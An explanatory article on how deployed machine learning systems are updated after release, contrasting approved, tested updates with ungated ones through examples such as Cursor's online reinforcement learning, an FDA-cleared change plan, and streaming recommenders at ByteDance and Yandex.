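# Governed learning and ungoverned adaptation in deployed machine learning systems

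## What makes learning after deployment governed or ungoverned

A machine learning system is software whose behavior depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Developers commonly train the weights, test the result, release it, and leave the weights unchanged until the next version. In some systems, developers or learning procedures they have started keep adjusting the weights after release, based on what happens in use. Arrangements for these changes differ mainly in who must approve a change before it reaches users and what evidence they need.

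Two products show how wide the difference can be. Cursor sells a code editor with a coding assistant, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor converts users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights and runs the new version against its own test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor ships the new version, as often as every five hours. Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyzes lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Because it is a medical device, Imvaria needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In November 2025 the FDA cleared it together with a plan for its future changes (FDA, 2025). Imvaria may retrain the model on new data, alter its architecture or add inputs, provided that statistical tests specified in advance show that it performs no worse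 than before. Imvaria must make a new submission for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Imvaria and Cursor both test updates before releasing them. An outside body agreed in advance which changes Imvaria may make and what tests each change must pass, whereas Cursor decides both itself.

### Updates, and four ways of making them

An update is any lasting change to what a deployed system does, whether the change is in its weights, memory, skills or instructions. A coding assistant that stores a note about a project and reads it before every later task has changed, even though its weights have not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes online model updates, memory revisions and learned skills among the changes that can affect an agent's permissions. It adds that a change's size is a poor guide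 to whether it matters, since a small configuration change may matter when a large external one does not. Updates can also come from outside. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) points out that the provider of a hosted model can replace it while the customer's instructions stay the same.

The terms for changes to a model's weights overlap, and people use them loosely. Online learning updates the weights as each new observation or small batch arrives. In periodic retraining, engineers collect data over a longer period, fit a model to it and release the result as a new version. GitHub has shipped several major updates of its edit-suggestion model this way. For medical devices, the standards body ISO also distinguishes retraining after a period of use from learning continuously from patient data. Online fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data from its own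 deployment, usually in batches. Composer and Cursor's autocomplete model are both examples. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for the autocomplete model.

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of data or tasks, on any schedule, while trying to keep its earlier abilities. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, use the term more broadly for any learning that continues to change the weights after developers have saved the model. Several of these terms can apply to the same system.

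None of them determines whether an update is governed. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a system observes feedback, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it. An online learner can propose a change within seconds, using a copy that no user sees, and then wait a month for approval. A company can also release a model that it retrains once a year without anybody's approval.

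### Drift, forgetting and the usual remedies

The main reason to update a deployed system is drift, which is change over time in the data the system meets or in the relation it was trained to predict. Goodman and colleagues, at a US Navy aviation laboratory, trained a small image classifier on pictures of digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. The same model classified digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The relation can also change while the inputs stay the same, as it does in Akhtyamov's simulation of credit compliance. The old rule flagged certain alerts when an ownership stake reached 25%, and a reinterpretation raised the threshold to 30% or more. This changed the correct answer for a case with a 28% stake.

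Retraining the model on the new data can fix this, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Suppose engineers retrain the digit classifier only on pictures turned by 90 to 120 degrees. Nothing in that training rewards reading upright digits, so it can overwrite the weights that the classifier used to read them.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows the mechanism. Suppose its error is $(w-1)^2$ on the old data and $(w-3)^2$ on the new data. Training on the new data alone ends at $w=3$, wherever it started, where the error on the old data is 4. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for facts in language models, showing that without safeguards the new text entirely determines where training ends. The pretrained model learns new facts faster than one trained from scratch, but it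 loses the old ones.

Replay, one of the two usual remedies, mixes old data into the new training. With equal shares of each, the toy model settles at $w=2$, with an error of 1 on both. Regularization, the other, leaves the old data out and adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights. Training then minimizes

$$(w-3)^2+\lambda(w-1)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{3+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

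At $\lambda=1$ the answer is again 2. A very large $\lambda$ holds $w$ near 1, so the model learns almost nothing. With only one weight, no method can fit both data sets, because each requires a different value. Large models usually have more freedom to fit both. Elastic weight consolidation, a common form of regularization, uses this freedom by penalizing changes most in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

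The strength of replay is also adjustable. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes full replay, which trains on every earlier data set along with the current task's data. *RECALL* (2026) compares full replay, replay of selected tasks, elastic weight consolidation, and smaller update steps in models that control robots. All of these methods improve the candidate that training produces, but whether it should replace the version in use is a separate decision.

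### The gated update rule

Zhou and colleagues write that decision as a rule, which in simpler notation reads:

$$s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\text{Apply}(s_t,c_t) & \text{if } \text{Gate}(c_t;\,e_t,a_t,r_t)=1\\ s_t & \text{if it returns } 0\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state of the system and $c_t$ is a candidate update, a proposed change that does not yet affect users. The gate accepts, rejects or defers the candidate. Its decision depends on the validation evidence $e_t$, the record $a_t$ of where the candidate came from and who has authority over it, and the scope $r_t$ within which the system may use it. If the gate returns 1, the system applies the candidate to produce the next state; otherwise the state stays the same. A deferred candidate, like a rejected one, does not affect users, but it can be resubmitted with more evidence. Zhou and colleagues state the rule for an agent's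 stored knowledge and surrounding software, but it applies equally well when $s_t$ is a set of weights.

The notation omits several decisions, including who or what proposes the candidate. In both governed and ungoverned systems, the learning process itself often does this, based on the observed errors. In Akhtyamov's simulation, analysts review every case that the system flags but only 5% of those it clears, so most of the observed errors are false alarms, which are easiest to reduce by flagging fewer cases.

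The effect of a gate depends on the evidence it requires. Akhtyamov's gate required a statistically significant reduction in the kind of error that prompted the proposal, and allowed at most 0.5% of previously correct cases to go wrong. Over 90 runs it admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 raised the error rate on past cases that the gate had not used. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors in recent cases, the same loops admitted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. The experiment used random search instead of a language model, and its library of repairs was built to include the right one, so it provides evidence about gates but hardly any about how well real agents invent changes.

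It also showed one way a strict gate can fail. When Akhtyamov scored candidates against answers from before the rule change, the gate rejected all of them, because a correct adaptation counts as an error under the old rule. Someone had to encode the new rule before the gate could accept a correct adaptation.

Authorization is permission for an update, given by a person, a body or a pre-agreed rule that the learning process cannot alter. The software of Goodman and colleagues keeps a reserved set of weights and an active set that goes on learning. It copies the active set over the reserved one when three conditions hold: a human supervisor has approved, or a setting makes approval unnecessary; the new weights meet the safety and performance standards; and the old weights either fail those standards or, if the operator has asked for maximum performance, do worse than the new ones. Changing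 that one setting removes the need for human approval without changing the rest of the code. In *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026), permission can lapse, and each candidate can be released only while the responsible operator keeps its authorization active. The paper also warns that pausing learning does not by itself keep a robot or vehicle safe.

Scope determines which users receive the change. A remembered fact may affect one person or project, while new weights may reach every customer at once. Zhou and colleagues argue that the gate should be stricter the further a faulty update could spread, which seems right. A narrow first release also lets engineers collect evidence before a wide one.

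The last decision is how to undo the change. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded version, though it cannot reverse decisions that people have already acted on. It requires someone to have kept that version and to know which version was running when the trouble began. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists missing version control among the risks of medical AI and describes traceable versions as especially important for models that adapt in use. An edit to an instruction is easier to undo than a weight update, because it shows up as a difference between two texts and an engineer can reverse that edit alone. Akhtyamov notes that a weight update does not break down into named changes. Restoring an old set of weights discards the good changes made since then along with the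 bad.

### Five regimes

Governed learning requires that each update be authorized on stated evidence before it takes effect, and that someone record it. In ungoverned adaptation, updates take effect without such authorization, even if engineers monitor the results. Actual practice falls into five regimes.

| Regime | What lets a change through | Who authorizes it | Example | Governed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
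| Frozen | Nothing does | There is nothing to authorize | A model that stays as released | Yes, trivially |
| Authorized release by release | A review of each candidate | A person or body, each time | A device change that needs a new FDA submission | Yes |
| Authorized in advance within a change envelope | Tests agreed beforehand, for listed kinds of change | Whoever approved the envelope | Fibresolve under its change plan | Yes, if the maker records each change |
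| Passed by an automatic test | A satisfactory test result | Whoever fixed the criteria and answers for them, if anyone does | Composer | Depends on that person or body |
| Ungated | Nothing has to; changes apply as they arise | Nobody | A ranking model whose live weights move with every click | No |

Learning is ungoverned when it lacks authorization, so a company with excellent monitoring and fast rollback may still run an ungoverned system. A system is governed if a committee approves every release, though it may still be a bad system if the committee only glances at one number before approving.

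Automatic tests are hard to classify. A test counts as authorization only if someone outside the learning process fixed its criteria and is accountable for them. If the learning process can influence the criteria, we learn little from a pass, and if nobody is accountable for them, nobody is responsible for noticing when they become the wrong criteria. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's test suites without giving pass marks or naming who is accountable for them, so their account does not settle whether passing those tests counts as authorization. Automatic tests can also be hard to distinguish from the ungated regime. Akhtyamov labels the comparison system "no gate", although it ran a check on every candidate, albeit a poor one.

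"Governed learning" is a descriptive label, not an established legal or technical term. Zhou and colleagues apply "governed" to updates to coding products, and *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) applies it to the software in which agents run, where a human must review any lesson before agents may reuse it. In *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science*, FDA scientists Connor, Li and colleagues (2022) instead contrast a "locked" model, which should return the same result whenever it receives the same input, with an "adaptive" one, which keeps learning in use. These terms don't specify who permits a model to change.

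### Adaptiveness and certifiability

Adaptiveness is how quickly and fully a system's behavior follows changes in its environment. A strict gate can reduce it by delaying updates or blocking good candidates, but frequent updating does not guarantee it. Goodman and colleagues found that retraining made no significant difference to accuracy when they rotated their digits quickly. When they rotated them more slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept the classifier useful well outside its original range. Connor and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a drug will injure the liver. They retrained it as newer drugs came in and compared the results with the locked original on five groups of drugs, sorted by approval date. Retraining improved the main performance measure in only one group. Each group had between 44 and 61 drugs, so chance could explain much of the pattern,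 but the result does not support the assumption that a model improves whenever it is trained on more data.

Certifiability is how far people can establish stated claims about a system, and how far those claims stay valid for the version in use. Keeping claims valid is difficult when a system changes, because a test runs only one version on a sample of cases. If the sample is fair, statistics justify a conclusion about how that version will perform on similar cases, but the test alone doesn't justify a conclusion about a different version.

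Even if a new version scores the same as the old one, it can be worse for some users. If each answers 950 of the same 1,000 cases correctly, their results could still differ on as many as 100 cases, because each could fail on 50 that the other gets right. Users whose work lies among the 50 newly failing cases would then have a worse product. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of cases gained and the share lost separately.

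Drift can make a test result out of date without any update, as it did for the digit classifier, so freezing a system preserves only part of its certifiability. Frequent updates make results out of date much faster. If an independent laboratory took two weeks to evaluate a model that changed every five hours, its findings would describe a version 67 releases old. To apply them to the version in use, the laboratory would have to repeat the test or give a separate argument that later versions can differ only by a limited amount from the one it tested.

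## Scheduled retraining and streaming updates

Companies keep most prediction, recommendation and advertising systems current through either scheduled retraining or streaming updates. Scheduled retraining happens every day, week or month and produces a finished model that someone can test before release. In streaming, a training program adjusts the weights as clicks and purchases arrive and copies them every few minutes to the servers that respond to users, so engineers have to set a copy aside if they want a finished model to test before release.

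### The retraining pipeline

Retraining starts either on a schedule or when a monitored number crosses a limit. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), which concerns models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities in factories, gives common versions of both rules. Engineers may retrain daily or weekly when conditions drift slowly, or retrain once an error measure has stayed above its threshold for several periods in a row.

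People choose the retraining rule that software applies, often on little evidence. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted in 2021 and 2022 with 18 machine learning engineers. Their retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific procedure for choosing one. At one company, training took three or four hours, so engineers started each run as soon as the last had finished. Another company retrained daily so that nobody had to worry about whether the model was stale.

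In scheduled retraining, the pipeline takes a snapshot of the data. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware and uses the predictions to place them. Each night LEAP takes the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and trains on all but the most recent day, which it holds out for testing. This is a fairer test than a random sample because in use the model always predicts jobs that come after its training data. When the run finishes, LEAP saves the model as a separate version that later runs do not alter, and automatically redirects a pointer so that the production system loads it. The description of the nightly run mentions no minimum accuracy that the new model must reach.

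Other pipelines require a new model to meet a threshold at this point. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that recommends hardware for running language models. The tool promotes a candidate model only if its error is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the current model's and it was trained on at least as many records. In the promotion the paper reports, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, within the allowance. But each candidate is compared with the current model, so ten such rises in a row would all pass and raise the error by 3 points in total. Engineers could catch this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

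A candidate model that does well on past data may still fail on live traffic, so many companies release it in stages. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual stages. In a shadow deployment, the candidate processes live requests and engineers record its answers without showing them to users. In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of real traffic. An A/B test gives some users the old model and others the new one, then compares business results such as purchases.

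Shadow deployments can expose crashes, slow responses and odd predictions, but they cannot show whether people like a new recommender's choices. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) points out that users never interact with recommendations they do not see. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an industry checklist, recommends A/B testing every model change that first looks promising on past data.

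Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards that the company introduced in the first half of 2025. Uber runs thousands of models and retrains many of them daily or weekly. It requires validation before release, and shadow tests cover more than 75% of critical online uses. A new version starts with a small share of traffic, and software restores the previous version if error rates, latency or processor use cross set limits. Uber also monitors predictions, but a model that returned bad predictions quickly might not cross the limits that trigger this rollback.

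Each training run at Uber produces a standard report that people use in readiness reviews. Uber does not say whether they review every retrained model or only new designs. Its platform runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month, or about 670 a day. Many are presumably experiments, but close human review of every routine retraining still seems unlikely.

After release, monitoring can miss problems because correct answers arrive late. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes an algorithm that allows for such a delay. It sends a small share of requests to a new model and stores the model's predictions until the correct answers arrive. The algorithm promotes the new model if the evidence in its favor reaches a threshold. Otherwise the old model stays, and a failed check during the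 trial triggers a rollback. A person sets the thresholds, but nobody has to approve the switch.

Restoring the old weights may not be enough to undo an update. If engineers had also changed an input from days since the last purchase to hours, the old model would treat a value of 48 hours as 48 days. *Reshaping the SDLC* recommends recording the model together with the input definitions and search indexes it depends on, and restoring them as a unit. The old version must also still exist, and LEAP keeps each model only for a limited time.

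### Updating on a stream

Online logistic regression is one of the simplest streaming learners. It predicts the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no event, such as a click, from a list of features $x$ and their weights $w$, and then corrects the weights once the outcome $y$ is known:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}, \qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(y-p)\,x$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The usual measure of error is $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)x$, so the update moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error.

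Suppose a video app uses three features, which are a constant that is always 1, whether the video is about cooking, and whether it is about football. Their weights are $-2$, $0.8$ and $0.5$. A cooking video scores $-2+0.8=-1.2$, which gives a predicted click probability of 0.231. If the user clicks and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the first two weights each rise by $0.1\times(1-0.231)=0.077$, and the prediction for the next cooking video rises to 0.260. If the user does not click, both weights fall by 0.023 and the prediction falls to 0.223. A click moves the weights further here because the predicted click probability is below 0.5. The steps cancel on average when the prediction equals the true click rate.

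The same click raises the prediction for football videos from 0.182 to 0.194, because the predictions for both kinds of video use the same constant. If all users share the model, one person's click slightly changes the predictions for everyone.

### Monolith

Large recommenders apply the same idea to neural networks, usually in small batches. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did this at scale.

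To learn from a click, the system has to know what the user saw. Monolith gives each request a unique key and stores the features used for the recommendation under that key. The user's action later arrives with the same key, and a program called the joiner combines the two into a training example. Someone may take days to decide on a purchase, so the joiner moves older unmatched features from memory to disk.

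Most recommendations get no click, so Monolith trains on only a sample of these to stop them from swamping the clicks. This makes clicks look more common than they are. If 2% of recommendations get a click and the trainer keeps one in ten of the rest, clicks make up 17% of the examples. Monolith corrects for this when it serves predictions. With these numbers, it would subtract $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ from each score, which brings 17% back down to 2%.

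Monolith keeps one copy of the weights for training and another for serving. Most of the weights are in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user, video or other item. About once a minute, Monolith sends the serving machines only the rows that have changed. In Liu and colleagues' example, an update of 100,000 rows is about 400 megabytes, while the whole model is several terabytes. The neural network's weights change more slowly, and ByteDance copied them once a day, when traffic was low. The serving model could therefore combine minute-old rows with day-old network weights. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from the mismatch.

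To test how much speed matters, they took seven days of public advertising data from the company Criteo, trained a model on the first five, and simulated streaming over the last two. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

| Time between updates | AUC with streaming (%) | AUC without streaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
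| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Shortening the interval from five hours to one gained 0.12 points, but shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes gained only 0.02, not much more than the reported uncertainty. The simulation did not test an interval as short as the one minute that ByteDance uses.

In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, streaming improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, far more than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues do not say how often ByteDance refreshed the batch-trained model used for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from updating every minute and how much from updating at all.

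The Monolith paper describes no check on the quality of new weights before the serving machines receive them. The system saves a snapshot of the training weights each day to recover from machine failures. The paper calculates that, with 1,000 machines and a 0.01% daily failure rate, ByteDance would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 users about once every ten days, and it describes this loss as acceptable. Engineers could presumably also use a snapshot to undo a bad update, but the whole model would lose up to a day's learning.

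### Update rates and checks in later systems

Yandex's *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the model that recommends tracks in Yandex Music. Its serving machines fetch new weights every ten minutes. The median time between a listener's action and the serving of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, partly because the system waits at least 15 minutes to collect each listening session. Filters remove suspected bots and fraud, very short listening histories, and traffic from experimental models from the training data. But the report's account of the update loop includes no test of the new weights after the trainer uploads them and before the serving machines download them.

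Yandex tested the overall design in an A/B test on smart speakers, where SONA raised the number of active users by 4.53% and listening time by 6.30% over the previous system. This is good evidence for the design and the way Yandex trains it, but the test cannot detect a fault in weights that the trainer produces months later.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, checks each new model version for compatibility before switching to it. *RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 107 weight updates a minute across a cluster, but this figure counts updates to individual serving workers, so several may involve the same new weights. Software first verifies that the new version fits the program that runs it, including its inputs, outputs and batch size. The server then briefly holds new requests, finishes the old ones on the old version, and switches to the new one. This prevents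 a request from mixing two versions, which matters because an update can change which video a code refers to. As *RecoGEM* describes it, the check would not stop a compatible model that recommended worse videos.

*MARS Technical Report* (2026) applies similar checks to recommender settings written by a language model. Software checks their format and permitted values twice, and engineers have a kill switch and one-click rollback. Restricting what the stream can change can also limit the damage from a bad update. The recommender in *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) trains in full once a day. Between full runs, its designers freeze the network weights of a central component and update only the tables.

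Pressure to update models quickly may remove the points at which updates could be checked. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the embedding tables in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit link takes over 26 minutes, so the updates could not keep up. They instead train small add-on matrices on the serving machines, which makes the transfer unnecessary but also removes the obvious point at which to hold an update back.

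Outsiders cannot tell from these papers whether the updates are governed. ByteDance, Yandex and Kuaishou do not say in them who can approve or block a routine update, or how large a drop in recommendation quality would stop one. Uber describes more safeguards, but it does not publish its quality thresholds or say who sets them. The papers are mainly about engineering performance, and the companies may run checks that they do not describe.

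### Feedback loops

A recommender determines what users see, and therefore which of its predictions get tested. Suppose 5% of viewers would click video A and 6% would click video B, but the model estimates 5% for A and 4% for B. If it shows only the video with the higher estimate, users never see B. The clicks confirm the estimate for A, no data arrive about B, and the mistake persists however often the model retrains. Showing B in 10,000 out of a million requests would yield about 600 clicks, enough to correct the estimate.

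LEAP has a similar loop because it learns from a job's speed only on the hardware it chose. Yandex's filter on experimental traffic prevents one such loop, but the main model still learns from listeners' responses to its own recommendations. Sometimes a loop also includes the reward model that scores candidate recommendations. *TAGR* (2026) describes such a case in Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, where the reward model learns from the same stream as the recommender. Misleading logs could therefore affect both models.

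In Yandex's SONA, one component proposes tracks and another, trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, ranks them. When Yandex trained the ranker only on tracks from past recommendations, its top ten shared an average of 3.0 tracks with the teacher's. Adding tracks that the current model was proposing raised the overlap to 5.7. Yet the two rankers did almost equally well on pairs of tracks from the logs, scoring 58.7% and 58.9% on a measure weighted by listeners' engagement. An approval test based only on logs would have missed most of the difference between the rankers.

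That experiment covers a single round of training. Akhtyamov's simulation of credit compliance measured a loop over many rounds. In that loop, judging updates on visible errors led the system to flag too few cases. The accounts from ByteDance, Yandex and Kuaishou include no comparable measurement from a live system.

### Giving a stream a version to approve

A gate has to test a fixed set of weights, but streaming updates have no natural stopping point. If testers spend an hour on the weights from noon, the training copy will have changed by the time they finish. A longer live test would not solve this, because SONA would serve about 2,000 successive sets of weights in two weeks. An A/B test of that length would measure how well the training procedure worked during those weeks, not the quality of any one version.

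Engineers can create a version by separating the copy that learns from the copy that serves users. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) proposes a design in which a working state does all the learning and users receive a committed version. The working state replaces the committed version only if it scores strictly higher on the most recent part of a stream of labeled examples kept out of training. If it is rejected, users stay on the existing committed version while the working state continues to learn.

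Monolith, SONA and RecoGEM also prepare new weights separately from those in service. SoftModel adds a test that the new weights must pass before release. A company could do the same with a recommender by copying its training weights at noon, comparing the copy with the served version for an hour, and releasing the copy at one o'clock if it scored better. Some users would have to receive the copy's recommendations during that hour, since clicks on the served version's choices favor that version. If the company repeated this hourly, the weights in service would be between one and two hours old. On the Criteo data, the loss from updating hourly instead of every half hour was tiny, though news or live video may change faster. Outcomes that take days, such as purchases, would need a longer test.

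Xie claims that no version enters service with a lower score than its predecessor on the evidence available at the time. The service could still get worse, because a candidate can score well by luck and recent examples may not cover everything that matters. For example, a shopping model that had forgotten Christmas buying patterns could pass in July. Xie also assumes that the operator, in this design a language model that teaches the system and runs its updates, may be careless but is honest.

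The experimental support is limited. Xie preregistered predictions and reports that several about the value of growing the network failed. SoftModel matched or beat elastic weight consolidation on three of four tasks. Its models take up kilobytes, so the results provide little evidence of how well the approach would work for a recommender of several terabytes.

A saved version is more useful if it includes the training state as well as the weights. With the weights alone, engineers can serve the old version again, but they cannot resume training exactly where it left off. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) defines a streaming recommender's checkpoint as the weights together with the training state, such as the optimizer's running statistics and the learning-rate schedule.

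### Update opacity

An update can pass a good gate and still mislead the people who rely on the system. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases in which expert users cannot explain why an update changed the system's answer to the same input. Experts learn from experience when to trust a system and where it tends to go wrong. After an update, what they learned may no longer apply, so they may trust the new version in the wrong cases, even if it is better on average.

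This can happen because nobody recorded the change, because users cannot access the record, or because the record is too technical or too long to use when they need it. Ferrario and Hatherley reject three simple responses. Announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices, announcing none would leave them with false expectations, and stopping updates would let the system become outdated as its environment changes.

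In one example, a system helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. New scanner software changes the images, so the supplier retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about this change relies on a recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system met its requirements and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

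Ferrario and Hatherley propose two kinds of threshold. The supplier first lists the properties that matter, such as accuracy, robustness and security, and measures them after each update. Fixed cut-offs divide the results into levels, and a change of level leads to a stronger response, such as reassessment or rollback. Within a level, the supplier tells users about an update if

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\,m(t_i)\big)>\varepsilon,$$

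where $m(t_0)$ holds the measurements at first deployment, $m(t_i)$ holds those after update $i$, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between them. Suppose accuracy goes from 0.92 to 0.93 and the share of patients over 75 with a transfer recommendation goes from 0.30 to 0.38. If $\Delta$ adds up the absolute changes, the distance is 0.09, and a threshold of 0.05 requires a notice. If the supplier had measured accuracy alone, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would have heard nothing. The rule therefore depends heavily on someone anticipating which changes will matter to users.

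The notice should suit its reader. For the doctor, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner on the triage screen saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a comparison one click away. Auditors would get the full record. They have not tested the scheme and leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each field.

Comparing every version with the original helps when updates are frequent, because many small changes in one direction eventually trigger a notice. But once the system passes the threshold, the rule as written requires a notice after every later update, even one that changes almost nothing. At SONA's pace, that could mean 144 notices a day. Resetting the baseline after each notice would prevent this, but a user who missed one notice would then get no reminder of what had changed.

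## Training on live user feedback

Engineers can hold back a recommender's new weights for testing while a separate copy keeps learning. This is harder when a company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on its users' reactions. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make outputs with high scores, called rewards, more likely. The method Cursor uses for its code editor needs reactions to the newest version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next one.

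### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Often nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next, and showing no suggestion is then better than distracting them with a wrong one.

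One way to achieve this is to filter the suggestions. Jain cites an analysis from 2022 which found that GitHub's Copilot scored each suggestion with a small model that took 11 inputs, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead retrained the model that writes the suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

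$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so the threshold may vary from case to case.

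The training program then has to find the change in the weights $\theta$ that raises the average reward $J$. In reinforcement learning the model is called a policy, and $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, which here is the state of the user's code. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of steepest increase:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\cdot R(s,a)\big]$$

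Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward and $P$ is the distribution of situations that users create. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. The program multiplies it by the action's reward and averages the result over many actions. It can compute this average from logged suggestions and reactions, without modeling why users accept some suggestions and reject others.

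For example, suppose a policy has one weight, $\theta$, and shows a suggestion with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.5. The slope of $\log q$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-q=0.5$, so each accepted suggestion contributes $0.5\times0.75=0.375$ to the average and each rejected one contributes $-0.125$. Showing nothing, which happens half the time, contributes 0. If users would accept 40% of these suggestions, the average is 0.0375 and training makes the suggestion more likely. At 10%, the average is −0.0375 and training makes it less likely.

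For any $q$, the average is $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$, which shrinks toward zero as $q$ does. A model that almost never shows a certain kind of suggestion therefore learns almost nothing about it, just as a recommender learns nothing about a video it never shows.

The formula averages over actions taken by the current policy, which also explains why Cursor has to release new versions so often. After a single update, the logs contain only the previous version's suggestions, so they lack user reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. Engineers can reweight old data to correct for this, but the estimates become noisier as the two versions diverge. Cursor instead rolls out the new version and collects fresh data, known as on-policy data. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

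A two-week review of every version would thus allow one training step in the time that otherwise allows about 170 to 220. As a compromise, developers could collect data from a small group of volunteers while everyone else stays on an approved version. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an outside team's reproduction of Cursor's method, suggests starting with users who opt in to new-model experiments. One percent of Tab's traffic would still be 4 million requests a day, though Jain does not say how many requests a useful training step needs.

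The company reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests was the same, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. Nearly all the benefit then came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, about 21 fewer per 100 the old model made. This helps users concentrate, but it is not evidence that the accepted code got better.

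Jain mentions no test that a new version must pass before users receive it. Going by that description, Tab's updates belong in the ungated regime, although people at Cursor designed the reward and presumably decided to make the resulting model the default.

### The Composer cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, takes on longer jobs in which it searches a project, edits files and runs commands, sometimes over dozens of steps. Cursor trains it first on simulated coding sessions, where it can attempt the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, an engineer at Cursor's infrastructure supplier Fireworks, gives 16 or 128 attempts as examples in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Comparing the attempts gives a fairly precise signal of which ones went well. A live request produces only one attempt, so its signal is noisier, and if the attempt goes wrong, the user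 has to deal with it. In the same interview, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that live training cannot create a model from scratch, because people would not use a bad model and so would give it no feedback.

Cursor trains on live sessions because simulated ones lack a real user. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a model of the user would introduce its own errors.

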